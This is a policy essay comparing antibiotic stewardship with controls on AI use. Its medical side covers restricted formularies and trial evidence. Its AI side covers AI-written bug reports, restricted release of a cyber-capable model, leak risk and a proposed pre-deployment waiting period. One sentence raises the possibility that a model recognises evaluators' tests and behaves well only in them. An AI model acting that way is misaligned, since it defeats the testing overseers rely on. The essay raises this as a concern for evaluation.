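Experts are much more confident that overprescribing antibiotics could cause a tragedy of the commons than the mathematical models justify. Colman and colleagues cite a survey of 1,530 American infectious-disease professionals in which 96% held this belief. *Antibiotic Use as a Tragedy of the Commons* observes that models can rarely provide evidence of such a tragedy or define when it would occur. The professionals may still be right about many drugs, since those models omit side effects and most were not fitted to particular infections. But a policy that treats every use as depleting a shared resource needs evidence about the drug in question.

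### Hospitals that share patients

Free-riding can also mean failing to pay for a protection. Smith, Levin and Laxminarayan studied this in *Strategic interactions in multi-institutional epidemics of antibiotic resistance* (2005), which models how much hospitals spend on infection control, such as isolating patients who carry resistant bacteria. As Science News explained at the time, each hospital in the model spends money on prevention to reduce what it spends on infected patients. A patient may pick up resistant bacteria in one hospital and take them to another, so other hospitals get part of the benefit of good control.

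Suppose a hospital can spend 1 on infection control and save the hospitals in its area a total of 4 by preventing infections. If it shares patients equally with one other hospital, it saves 2 itself, so it spends the money. If it shares them with nine others, it saves only 0.4 and does not spend the money, although the area would have gained 3. In the published model, which is more elaborate, each hospital also rationally spends less when there are more hospitals in the area. Smith and colleagues therefore predicted more resistance in city hospitals than in rural ones. City hospitals may also have more resistance because their patients are sicker, so finding this pattern would not confirm the explanation.

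In the model, as more patients arrive already carrying resistant bacteria, a hospital does best to spend more on containing strains that spread slowly and less on those that spread fast. Once the share of such patients is large enough, the best policy even for the area as a whole can switch abruptly from containing the bacteria to doing nothing. Laxminarayan (2005) suggested that spillovers between hospitals might help explain why so many of them had responded weakly to resistance. Smith and colleagues recommend that hospitals in a region plan jointly.

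### How doctors explain their own prescribing

Most doctors surely care about strangers at least a twentieth as much as they care about themselves, which in the worked example would be enough to stop them overusing antibiotics. In *Optimizing antibiotic prescribing*, a review of research on how people conserve shared resources, Tarrant, Colman and colleagues (2019) explain why that concern has so little effect on prescribing.

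Resistance is hard to see. When Cape Town was running out of water, the city published a "Day Zero" when the taps would run dry and measured how much individual households were using. Doctors usually have no such figures for the drugs on their ward. A single prescription is also only loosely linked to later resistance, because one class of drug can promote resistance to another and each decision adds so little. Doctors therefore tend to see resistance as a problem that other people cause. They also act for both the patient and society, and are trained to put the patient first. Tarrant and colleagues conclude that conserving antibiotics is "less about controlling wilful individuals" than about this divided duty.

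Interviews with doctors support that account. Dickson, Jordan and Vijayan (2026), in *Feeling the Vibes*, held three group discussions with 25 junior doctors at an American teaching hospital. The doctors knew that broad-spectrum drugs promote resistance, and some were uneasy about it, but they kept patients on the drugs because they feared the patients would get worse. One recalled patients who had gone to intensive care after the team cut back too soon. The doctors treated young patients and those with weak immune systems especially heavily. Several said senior colleagues gave inconsistent reasons for their choices, and one called the length of a course "vibes based". In *Prevalence, drivers and surveillance of antibiotic resistance and antibiotic use*, a study of rural China, more than half of 30 doctors said uncertainty about the diagnosis drove them to prescribe.

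This is a serious objection to calling prescribers free-riders, but it affects the choice of remedy more than the arithmetic. The doctors in Colman and colleagues' model overprescribe because they are wholly devoted to their patients, so reproaching them for selfishness would achieve nothing. Uncertainty about whether an infection is bacterial then raises *b*, the antibiotic's expected benefit to the patient. If a missed bacterial infection would do the patient 50 units of harm and the chance of one is 10%, an antibiotic is worth 5 to the patient on average. A quick test that lowered the chance to 1% would reduce its value to 0.5. A doctor who counted the harm of a prescription as 1 would prescribe before the test and hold back after it.

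Self-interest also plays a part. *Effects of Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices of Primary Care Providers* draws on 36 interviews in the United States. One doctor compared a practice to a shoe shop and said that patients who are refused an antibiotic "don't come back to you". Another worried about lawsuits. *Opportunities and barriers to implementing antibiotic stewardship in low and middle-income countries* reports interviews with 35 doctors and pharmacists in Ethiopia, 34 of whom thought misuse was widespread. The doctors generally considered it worse in community pharmacies and private hospitals, where money was a major motive. Interviews may understate such motives, since few people like to admit that they prescribe for profit.

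A second objection is that many people get too few antibiotics. In poor countries, people still die of infections that a cheap drug would cure. Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues point out that antibiotics also substitute for clean water, sanitation and infection control, in both farming and medicine. A lower government quota will not reduce the need for antibiotics among families without clean water.

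Under the formula, a crude cut in prescribing can do more harm than good. Suppose ten prescriptions each do a total harm of 20. Eight are each worth 1 to the patient, and the other two are each worth 100 because they save a life. Stopping all ten avoids harm of 200 but gives up benefits of 208, while stopping only the eight avoids harm of 160 and gives up benefits of 8. *Ethics and antibiotic resistance* notes that treating resistance as a commons problem implies that policy should regulate consumption, perhaps above all else. If regulators can't tell which prescriptions save lives, that emphasis can lead to deaths.

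### From Fleming's warning to the Swann report

In *Penicillin*, his Nobel lecture, Fleming (1945) imagined a Mr X who buys the drug in a shop for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving streptococci become resistant and infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works. As in the free-rider model, the harm falls on someone other than the user. However, Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough", which warns against weak doses but gives no reason to use the drug less often.

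Britain acted on the warning within two years. In 1947 the Minister of Health, Aneurin Bevan, introduced the Penicillin Bill in Parliament (Hansard, 1947). Wartime rules had restricted the drug because it was scarce. It was now plentiful, but Bevan wanted to control it because of resistance. He had consulted four experts, including Fleming, and did not want the drug to become "the plaything of quacks" selling penicillin lipstick and rouge.

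Members of Parliament disagreed about who would suffer from the misuse of penicillin. Bevan described a person who takes small amounts for years and then gets no help from the drug in an operation. In his example the user bears the harm, and the law protects people from their own ignorance. Another member, Linstead, added that treating soldiers in Italy for venereal disease had produced resistant organisms. These harm other people, so even a well-informed user has little private reason to prevent them.

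The Act allowed only doctors, dentists, vets and people acting under their direction to supply or administer penicillin, according to Hansard (1951). In that debate the government asked Parliament to loosen the rule for merchant seamen, because nobody on a ship without a doctor could lawfully give them penicillin. The Act dealt with Mr X but did not limit how much doctors prescribed. Bevan had also said that the government did not want to control bulk sales or exports, because supply was ample.

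Farmers had a different reason to use antibiotics, which was to make livestock grow faster. Stewart recounts that researchers discovered this effect by accident in 1949. American farmers quickly began using antibiotic feeds, which the United States officially licensed in 1951. Britain amended its Penicillin Act to allow them in 1953, although members of Parliament knew of the risk. One asked whether "we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs".

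Competition probably made it hard for any one farmer to give up antibiotic feed. The first farmer to use it produces meat more cheaply and keeps the savings as profit. Once most farms use it, the extra supply lowers the price of meat and much of the gain goes to shoppers, but a farmer who stops using it still has higher costs than the neighbours. *b* is then the loss a farmer avoids by continuing to use the feed. In 1969, 16 years after Parliament allowed the feed, the government-commissioned Swann report argued that it contributed to resistance and recommended a partial ban.

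Optimism about new drugs made restraint seem less necessary. Companies were discovering antibiotics so fast in the 1950s that any one of them seemed replaceable, and research interest in resistance fell. By the time discovery slowed in the late 1960s, more than 80% of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections were resistant to penicillin, both inside and outside hospitals.

Under ordinary sales, drug companies also earn more when they sell more. A patent's owner has little reason to preserve a drug's effectiveness for the years after the patent expires, when other firms will sell cheap copies. The doctor, the patient and the manufacturer can all gain from a prescription whose harm falls mainly on people who have no part in the decision. Paying companies a fixed amount to keep a drug available, known as delinked payment, would remove the motive to sell more.

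### Who pays for an AI-written report

Users of AI bear very different shares of the harm they cause. A hospital whose doctors lose their unaided skill will treat its own patients worse, so it has a reason of its own to maintain that skill, provided it notices the loss. Someone who bids for a coding job with an AI-written proposal is one of a great many bidders, so they bear almost none of the damage to employers' trust, and stopping would help their rivals.

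People who search software for flaws are in a similar position to the bidder. Stenberg, who leads the curl project, quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security software vendor. An AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings, about 1,000 of them rated high severity. Reviewing them all at 30 minutes of an engineer's time each would take 1,780 hours, nearly a year of full-time work, and cost about $128,000. That is about $36 per finding, compared with 9 cents for the scan.

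The review would cost about 400 times as much as the scan, but that alone does not make the scan wasteful. If one finding in ten were a real flaw, the firm would have found 356 flaws at about $360 each, which may well be a bargain. If only one in a hundred were real, each would cost about $3,600. The estimate could be too high, because the vendor has an interest in making unfiltered scans look expensive and the 30 minutes per finding is its own assumption. It could also be too low, because reports to curl take far longer to assess.

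The incentive to scan depends on who pays the $128,000. In the vendor's example, the firm that ordered the scan presumably reviews its own software, so it bears both costs and will scan less, or filter the findings better, if the results are not worth the money. When an outsider scans an open-source project and sends in everything the tool produces, the outsider pays $315 and volunteers do the rest of the work. A modest bounty, or credit for a single published flaw, can make the scan worthwhile for the outsider even if the project gains little. The company that runs the AI model earns its fee either way and, like a drug company, earns more when its product is used more.

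Requiring senders to confirm each finding first moves that work to the person who decides whether to scan, which is the same change as raising the user's share of the harm above 5% in the worked example.

Proposed code changes raise the same issue. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Maintainers estimated that about a quarter of what they receive across all projects is poor or written by AI, and nearly a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Burnout had become the main worry about AI-assisted work for maintainers of the large projects, while those on smaller projects still worried most about code quality.

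The size pattern resembles Smith and colleagues' prediction about city hospitals. Someone who submits careless work to a project with three contributors will soon have to live with the consequences, whereas a stranger who submits it to a project with hundreds does almost none of the reviewing. But large projects are also better known, and contributing to them looks better on a CV, so the survey cannot separate the two explanations. The estimate is also rough, because it combines low-quality changes with AI-written ones, which may be good, and is based on impressions instead of counts.

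Contributors gave a more favourable account of their own work. Six in ten said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to submitting it unchecked, though careless contributors may not have answered the survey. About one in five never mention that they used AI, which makes it harder for maintainers to know which code to check more closely. Only about a third of projects have a formal policy allowing AI-assisted work, and one in ten ban it. About a quarter of maintainers have no way of checking such code.

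AI also helps reviewers, and three in four maintainers use it to vet submissions. AI users in the survey reported writing code in about half the time and spending over 40% less time on review. When each review takes 40% less time, total review time falls only if submissions grow by less than two-thirds. The savings also shrink on harder work, and about one in five developers said AI slows them down on the most complex tasks.

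### Competing developers and countries

A developer that holds back a powerful model gives up income, and rivals may release something similar anyway. Suppose a release would earn the developer 1 over the next year and cause harm of 20 by helping attackers find flaws faster than people can repair them. If the developer would bear 10% of that harm, through damage to its own systems and reputation, its share would be 2. That is more than it would earn, so a developer without rivals would hold the model back.

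Now suppose a rival is three months from releasing an equally capable model, and customers who go to the rival stay there. The developer still loses the full 1 if it holds back, but it delays the harm by only three months. That avoids a loss of 5, of which the developer's share is 0.5, so it releases the model. On these figures, restraint is worthwhile only for a developer that is more than six months ahead. Competition can therefore lead to overuse even among developers who bear a fairly large part of the damage, because each expects its own restraint to prevent little of it.

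Developers sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A lead over rivals, fear for the company's reputation or concern for other people could each explain that decision. A single case can't show which of these mattered, or whether Anthropic would still hold back after a rival's release.

Countries face the same calculation. Suppose a use of AI is worth 1 to the country that allows it and does harm of 20 worldwide. A country that suffers a quarter of the harm loses 5 and has reason to forbid the use, while a country that suffers 1% loses only 0.2 and does not. In 1947 Britain controlled penicillin at home but left exports free, as one would expect of a country that counted only its own losses. Smith and colleagues' tipping point has a counterpart in AI. Once people can download a sufficiently capable open-weight model from abroad, a national restriction prevents less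 harm, and a government may abandon it. International targets are one attempt to stop countries from waiting for each other to act.

A single formula cannot describe every failure to cooperate. Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*, identify at least nine distinct problems in antimicrobial resistance, and warn that the wrong diagnosis can lead to a useless or harmful policy. Besides the tragedy of the commons, their list includes these types, each of which has a likely counterpart in AI:

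- In a stag hunt, everyone would gain by cooperating but is afraid of being the only one to do so. Developers who would willingly delay a release if their rivals did are in this position, and reliable information about what the rivals are doing may be enough to help them.
- In a volunteer's dilemma, one party has to bear a cost for the benefit of all, and each hopes that somebody else will. Many firms depend on the same open-source program, and any of them could pay for its repair.
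- In a weakest-link problem, the least careful party determines how safe everyone is. One organisation that leaks an unpatched flaw can undo the secrecy of all the others.

A tax on use would do little for any of these. The firms that depend on an unmaintained program are not overusing it, and charging them per download would help only if the money paid for its maintenance.

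## Restricting access: reserved drugs and reserved models

When a use benefits the user but harms everyone else, one remedy is to let someone other than the user decide whether to allow it. Hospitals do this with restricted formularies, and AI companies with restricted releases. Hospitals have decades of evidence on how well this works, while the best-documented AI example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, began in April 2026.

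### How a restricted list works

In 1996, a 500-bed hospital in Queens, New York, adopted unusually strict limits on cephalosporins, a large family of antibiotics related to penicillin. Under the rules described in *Class Restriction of Cephalosporin Use to Control Total Cephalosporin Resistance* (Rahal, Urban and colleagues, 1998), doctors could still give the drugs to children, as a single dose before surgery, and for three particular infections, including bacterial meningitis. Any other use needed prior approval from the hospital's infectious-diseases section.

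Approval can come from a specialist doctor or a pharmacist on the stewardship team. *Improving the Quality of Hospital Antibiotic Use*, a review of stewardship for children, lists three drawbacks of requiring approval. Some doctors see it as a threat to their autonomy, decisions vary with who gives approval that day, and doctors may turn to drugs that need no approval.

A patient in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, can't wait for approval by phone, so emergencies need an exception. *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients* describes the usual one, which is to give the restricted drug at once and review it when results come back from cultures, the laboratory tests that grow bacteria from a sample and identify them. But a course started in an emergency can easily continue after the cultures show that an ordinary drug would work. An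 automatic stop order limits that risk.

The World Health Organization applies a similar idea to whole countries. Since 2017 it has sorted antibiotics into three groups. Access drugs are the usual first choices for common infections and are less likely to promote resistance. Watch drugs are more likely to promote it, and Reserve drugs are the last resort. The scheme covers 268 antibiotics, 30 of them in Reserve (Zanichelli, Bartoszko and colleagues, 2025, *WHO definitions for reserve antibiotics*). Doctors should use a Reserve drug only for carefully selected patients with confirmed or suspected life-threatening infections that resist several drugs, when the alternatives have failed or are unsuitable.

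The groups are labels, and the WHO cannot refuse anyone a drug. The WHO's *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025* (2025) presents the classification as a tool for monitoring use and setting targets. In 2024 all United Nations member states committed to making Access drugs 70% of human antibiotic use by 2030. A country can meet such a target without restricting anything. If 60 of every 100 courses are Access drugs, prescribing another 34 Access courses raises the share to 70% and leaves the other 40 courses unchanged.

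Even with a few hundred well-studied drugs, it is hard to decide which belong on the last-resort list, which the WHO calls Reserve. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the definition of Reserve doesn't make clear how much evidence a drug needs, that experts don't agree on a definition of multidrug resistance, and that there is little good evidence on when to give a Reserve drug before the laboratory has confirmed the infection. Resistance to colistin, a Reserve drug, has been rising among *Klebsiella pneumoniae* bacteria in China and European countries. In 2025 the WHO's expert committee considered changing the definitions but postponed the decision, probably until its 2027 meeting.

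### What prior approval achieved

The largest review of hospital stewardship (Davey and colleagues, 2017) combined 221 studies published up to January 2015. Davey and colleagues looked separately at restriction and at enablement, meaning advice or feedback. Cochrane summarises the review in *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*.

In 29 randomised trials with 23,394 patients, the share treated according to hospital policy rose from 43% to 58%. Average treatment time fell by 1.95 days from 11 days, and patients probably went home about a day sooner. About 11% of patients died in both the programme and comparison groups. Most of the trials had a high risk of bias, but the more reliable ones had similar results.

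Paiva and colleagues credit both restriction and enablement with these gains, but the 29 trials behind the rise from 43% to 58% mostly tested enablement. The evidence for restriction comes largely from interrupted time series. In those studies, both approaches were independently associated with better compliance, and restriction worked better when combined with enablement. Fewer than half of the restrictive programmes in the time series combined the two.

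The safety findings are therefore probably more reliable for advice than for prior approval. One trial and six other studies raised concerns that restriction delayed treatment and damaged trust between infection specialists and ward staff, though Davey and colleagues rated this evidence low-certainty. They thought more trials comparing stewardship with no stewardship were unlikely to change their conclusions, and called instead for research on the unintended effects of restriction.

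The review's evidence on resistance was much weaker. Across 11 studies, resistant Gram-negative bacteria fell by a median of 13%, but the middle half of the results ranged from a 35% fall to a 25% rise. Infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* fell by a median of 49% in seven studies. Davey and colleagues rated the certainty of both results as very low.

Two later comparisons tested whether it is better to approve a prescription before the patient takes the drug or to review it afterwards. Tamma and colleagues (2017), in *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention*, assigned two hospital medical teams to prior approval and two to later review, then switched them after four months. The teams cared for about 5,400 patients, just over a quarter of whom received antibiotics.

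Antibiotic use fell in the teams that began with review after prescribing and stayed level when they switched to prior approval. In the teams that began with prior approval, use hardly changed until they switched to review, when it fell. Four teams over eight months are too few to rule out other causes, but use fell under review whichever policy came first.

Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, tried a similar design in four community hospitals in North Carolina. The hospitals did not adopt strict prior approval because their leaders believed that doctors would not accept it. Instead, the patient received the first dose and a pharmacist then had to approve the rest. The later review took place after about three days.

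| Measure | Approval at the start | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Tamma: days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days (median) | 8 | 6 |
| Tamma: treatment against guidelines on day 1 | 34% | 57% |
| Tamma: treatment against guidelines on day 3 | 41% | 36% |
| Anderson: laboratory cultures available to the pharmacist | 28% | 53% |
| Anderson: drug judged inappropriate | 20% | 41% |
| Anderson: advice followed in full | 64% | 54% |
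| Anderson: doctors who chose another drug at least once to avoid the pharmacist | 26% | 38% |

Approval improved the first choice of drug, and later review improved the treatment that followed. Healio's *Post-prescription review associated with fewer days of antibiotic therapy* (2016) pairs Tamma's guideline percentages differently, but the table uses the published summary's version because it fits how the two methods work. A pharmacist who decides on the first day often does so before the laboratory has identified the microbe. The pharmacists in North Carolina probably found twice as much misuse at three days because they knew more by then, so the 20% is not evidence that approval had improved doctors' prescribing.

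The last row of the table is surprising because one would expect doctors to avoid an approval rule more often than a friendly review. Only about half of the doctors answered the survey, so the difference may be chance. Still, 25 of the 80 who answered the question admitted choosing a drug outside the scheme to get out of the conversation.

Tamma and colleagues favour combining prior approval with later review, and would prioritise later review where money is short. Approval alone may achieve little. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* describes a Chinese children's hospital where a restricted list with prior approval did not significantly reduce outpatient prescribing. Prescriptions fell by 59% after the hospital added audits with financial penalties, though the study had no control group.

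### England's fluoroquinolone cut

The strongest case for restriction comes from England, where *C. difficile* infections rose until 2006 and then fell by about 80%. The 2007 national policy was to improve infection control, avoid some antibiotics and minimise others, including fluoroquinolones, the quinolones that hospitals mostly use. Because these changes happened together, it was impossible to tell from the fall alone which had worked.

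In *Effects of control interventions on Clostridium difficile infection in England*, Dingle, Didelot and colleagues (2017) separated the effect of cleaner wards from that of cutting fluoroquinolone use. Cleaner wards should protect patients equally from all strains of the bacterium, whereas cutting fluoroquinolones should mainly reduce the strains that resist those drugs. The team analysed the genomes of more than 4,000 samples from England and abroad and sorted them by resistance.

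In Oxfordshire, resistant strains caused about 67% of *C. difficile* infections in September 2006 and about 3% in February 2013. Infections with resistant strains fell by almost half each year, while infections with susceptible strains did not change. Data from Leeds gave nearly the same result. Cases that patients probably caught from one another fell only among the resistant strains, which is hard to explain by better hygiene.

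The odds of resistance halved in about 55 weeks, roughly twice as fast as in Finland. Resistance kept falling even after fluoroquinolone use in Oxfordshire's hospitals began rising again in 2010. Meanwhile, England's total antibiotic prescribing was increasing, by 4.4% a year outside hospitals. Restricting the drug that drives the problem can therefore work even if overall antibiotic use grows.

The study was observational, and national cephalosporin prescribing tracked the decline in infections almost as closely as fluoroquinolone prescribing did. But *C. difficile* is naturally resistant to most cephalosporins, so if cutting them had caused the decline, infections from all strains should have fallen. The number of fluoroquinolone-susceptible infections did not change, which is good evidence against that explanation.

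### When restriction moves the problem elsewhere

After an outbreak of resistant *Klebsiella* in 1990, the hospital in Queens required approval for some cephalosporins. Resistance kept rising, and by 1995 nearly a fifth of its *Klebsiella* samples carried enzymes that destroy many of these drugs. In 1996 the hospital restricted the whole family, and use fell by 80% in a year.

New cases of resistant *Klebsiella*, including patients who carried it without being infected, fell by 44% across the hospital and by 88% in surgical intensive care. Over the same year, cases of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* resistant to imipenem, a powerful drug from another family, rose by 69%.

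Muder's *Controlling Antibiotic Resistance* (1998) reports that doctors who could no longer use cephalosporins turned to imipenem, and its use rose by 141%, from 197 to 474 grams a month. An editorial by Burke compared the result to "squeezing a balloon".

Imipenem was also on the restricted list, and had been since before 1996, so the extra prescriptions must have gone through the approval process or its exceptions. Each one presumably looked reasonable once cephalosporins were unavailable. An approver who judges requests one at a time can miss a change in the total.

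By weight, the increase in imipenem use was only 6% of the fall in cephalosporin use, although doses of different drugs are not directly comparable. Resistance to imipenem still rose sharply, so a modest shift towards a drug that strongly selects for resistance can matter more than the amount used suggests.

Rahal and colleagues considered the trade-off worthwhile because all but one of the imipenem-resistant samples were still susceptible to other antibiotics, and the hospital had fewer multidrug-resistant bacteria overall. Muder was less sure. The study did not report deaths or total antibiotic use, and it compared one year with the next in a single hospital. Restricting access requires measuring what people use instead, and the hospital did this for only a few drugs and microbes.

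### Project Glasswing and verified access

Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the closest AI counterpart to a restricted formulary. In May Anthropic said it had not released the model more widely because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. The company chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications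 and hardware, which had been poorly represented in the first group.

Security professionals have a second route through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets them use the company's other models for legitimate work, such as simulated attacks on a client's network, without some of the safeguards that normally block such requests. In June Anthropic planned to extend the programme so that many more organisations could use Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. OpenAI gives some open-source maintainers access to its restricted models through Patch the Planet, which PHP joined before its October emergency.

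Under a restricted formulary, a hospital decides whether a particular patient should receive a drug, so it can refuse a request from a trusted doctor. Glasswing instead approves organisations, and a partner, once admitted, can scan as much of its own code as it likes. Approving users works better against attackers than against well-meaning overuse, which is the main problem in medicine. A hospital that approved doctors instead of prescriptions would do little to reduce it. The planned verification programme would grant access for specific tasks, which is closer to the hospital's rule.

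Restricted release also did little to protect maintainers' time. Anthropic, which controlled access, sent thousands of reports to open-source projects, and some projects asked it to slow down. To protect maintainers' time, a restriction would have to limit how many reports each user sends as well as who can use the model.

Neither of Anthropic's announcements describes an emergency exception. A hospital under cyberattack might need the strongest model within the hour, and an approval process that takes weeks would be too slow. The medical solution would be to grant access immediately, log all use, and let the access expire after a few days unless a reviewer renewed it.

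Use is already shifting to unrestricted models. Anthropic acknowledged that many models on general sale could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that Glasswing had spurred other organisations to scan their code with those models. It sold them a tool for doing so. This scanning helps defenders, but anyone who wants a bounty can use the same models, and curl's maintainers receive the resulting reports. Like the partial cephalosporin rules in Queens before 1996, a limit on one model leaves similar ones in use.

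By December 2026, developers were releasing the strongest models to the public in stages. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the independent tester Artificial Analysis's index of model ability in late October, when only selected users had access to it. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were on general release. Governments can also restrict access. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive did not keep that line of models off the market for long, since Fable 5.2 was released to the public.

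### How much time a restricted release buys

A reserve antibiotic can stay effective for decades if doctors seldom use it. Holding back a model gives defenders only a head start, which ends when attackers can get something equivalent elsewhere. Chassang's proposed reserve of monitoring models is closer to the medical case, because those models would become less effective with exposure.

First, there has to be a head start. Schneier denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, but test results from the spring suggest that it was at least better at carrying out attacks. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. It also came first on two academic benchmarks of exploit building, but Anthropic had supported their development, so the British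 result is stronger evidence.

On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after Glasswing began.

One rival may have caught up much sooner. Calif's working attack on PHP, from an audit that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came about four months after Glasswing's launch. However, a single success with experts guiding the model does not prove equal ability, and the audit was part of a programme for selected projects. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the leaders in December. Restriction probably kept this level of ability from most attackers for between four months and a little over a year.

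The value of that time depends on how fast people repair software. From May to November, maintainers patched about 23 a week of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. At that rate, they would patch about 400 in four months and about 1,400 in 14 months. Nearly 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch in November, and clearing those alone would take almost four years. The patch count is too low and some of the reported flaws are not dangerous, but the gap is too large for either to close.

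The earlier example of a single flaw shows why a short queue matters. Attackers needed 120 days to exploit the flaw by hand and 60 days with AI tools. Repair took 69 days when reports waited 10 days for attention and 149 days when they waited 90. If a restricted release keeps the tools from attackers for 120 days, attackers who then start using them have a working exploit by day 180.

The benefit of a four-month restriction depends on the length of the queue. With the short queue, the restriction protects users against every flaw that finders report in the first 111 days, because users install the patch before attackers succeed by either method. With the long queue, repair takes 149 days and attackers working by hand need only 120, so the restriction doesn't protect users against any flaws.

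Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, and that it was discussing with other organisations how to expand the review and repair of open-source software. It reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, so a large part of the delay must come before and after the patch is written.

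### Leaks and the people left outside

The more organisations a company admits, the more likely it is that one will leak. If each independently has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the risk of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Details of the PHP flaws leaked in three ways before the planned release date, twice through firms with legitimate access to them.

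The damage from a leak depends on what leaks. If a partner's password gets out, the company can cancel it, because the model runs on the company's own computers. A leaked software flaw stays dangerous until users install the patch. If the model's files leak, the company permanently loses control of them, as if it had published them. Anthropic's security requirements for partners address the risk of leaked passwords and flaws, while protecting the model's files depends mostly on Anthropic.

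Giving fewer people access to a model makes leaks less likely but leaves more people without it. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing has roughly 200 members, at most one in a thousand of that number. Small hospitals and the governments of small countries are unlikely to meet a test based on harm to 100 million people, though an attack could be a disaster for their own patients or citizens.

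Some of the benefit reaches them anyway. If a partner repairs software that a small hospital uses, the hospital is safer once it installs the update. That is why Anthropic favoured vendors, and it is a good reason for widely used products. It helps less when a hospital runs software that no longer receives patches, or programs that a local contractor wrote. Those organisations need someone to look at their own systems, and they have the fewest staff to do it.

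Medicine has the same difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the Reserve definition suits rich countries best. In poorer countries, the last resort may be a Watch drug such as vancomycin, because hospitals can't get anything stronger. A rule that saves Reserve drugs for desperate cases doesn't help patients whose hospital has never stocked them.

Zanichelli and colleagues want future definitions to take access into account, and argue that countries also need help with supply and diagnostic tests. They point to SECURE, a joint project of the WHO and the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, which aims to widen access to essential antibiotics and promote their proper use. The AI equivalent would be a team that uses restricted tools to scan a small hospital's systems and fix the flaws it finds. The hospital would benefit without holding the tools, which would also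 reduce the number of possible leaks.

### A waiting period for developers

Restricting a model's release does not stop its developer from using it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would cover such internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggested that leading laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training.

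The faster development is, the more such a rule would slow it. If each new model takes 180 days to build, a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens the cycle to between 240 and 270 days, and the developer builds 25% to 33% fewer models over the same period. If AI assistance has shortened the cycle to 60 days, the same wait means 50% to 60% fewer models. These figures assume that work on the next model stops during the wait. Developers could probably use the time for tasks that don't need the new model, which would reduce the effect.

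The hospital trials suggest that a wait is useful when it brings new information. Later review worked well in North Carolina partly because laboratory culture results had arrived by then, which helped pharmacists give better advice. A sixty-day wait would help in a similar way if evaluators learned something about the model that they could not have known on the first day. They may learn little if the model recognises their tests and behaves well in them.

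A developer that waited alone would also lose ground to its rivals. If it stopped work on its next model during each wait, it would use up a six-month lead after two or three models. Amodei proposes legislation, which would bind every leading laboratory within one country's reach, but foreign developers could carry on.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks has a reasonable point about incentives, since Anthropic, Amodei's company, is a leading developer and can afford risk assessments and outside testers more easily than a new competitor can. The charge fits the waiting period less well. The wait would apply only to a developer that had just built a much stronger model, so it would affect the leading companies most,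 including Anthropic.

The effect would depend on how the law defined "much stronger". A threshold that rose with the best existing model would mostly restrain the leader. If it stayed fixed at today's level, companies that had already passed it could keep their advantage while those behind them had to wait before passing it, which would be close to what Sacks describes. The WHO has spent years trying to define a last-resort antibiotic. Lawmakers would have far poorer measurements of what models do, and the models change every few months.

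## Audit, feedback and prompts: changing use without forbidding it

Audit, feedback and prompts, unlike restriction, leave the decision with the user, so they could in principle reach the many uses of AI that no gatekeeper controls. Hospitals have also tested prompts in far larger randomised trials than those comparing prior approval with later review.

### Advice after the prescription

Since November 2024, South Korea has paid hospitals to run stewardship teams. *First Year Implementation and Performance* (Jeong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in the 78 participating hospitals accepted an average of 81.7% of the teams' advice, somewhat less than in Toronto. The hospitals approved 90% of about 571,000 requests for restricted drugs, with rates at individual hospitals ranging from 43% to 100%.

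Neither figure shows how much prescribing changed. A team can have a high acceptance rate because it gives advice that doctors welcome. In South Korea, 71 hospitals advised on doses after measuring drug levels in the blood, but only 52 advised doctors to switch to a narrower-spectrum drug. If nine in ten requests were approved, doctors may have asked only when they needed the drug, or approval may have been a formality. Jeong and colleagues found it difficult to assess short-term changes in antibiotic use and resistance.

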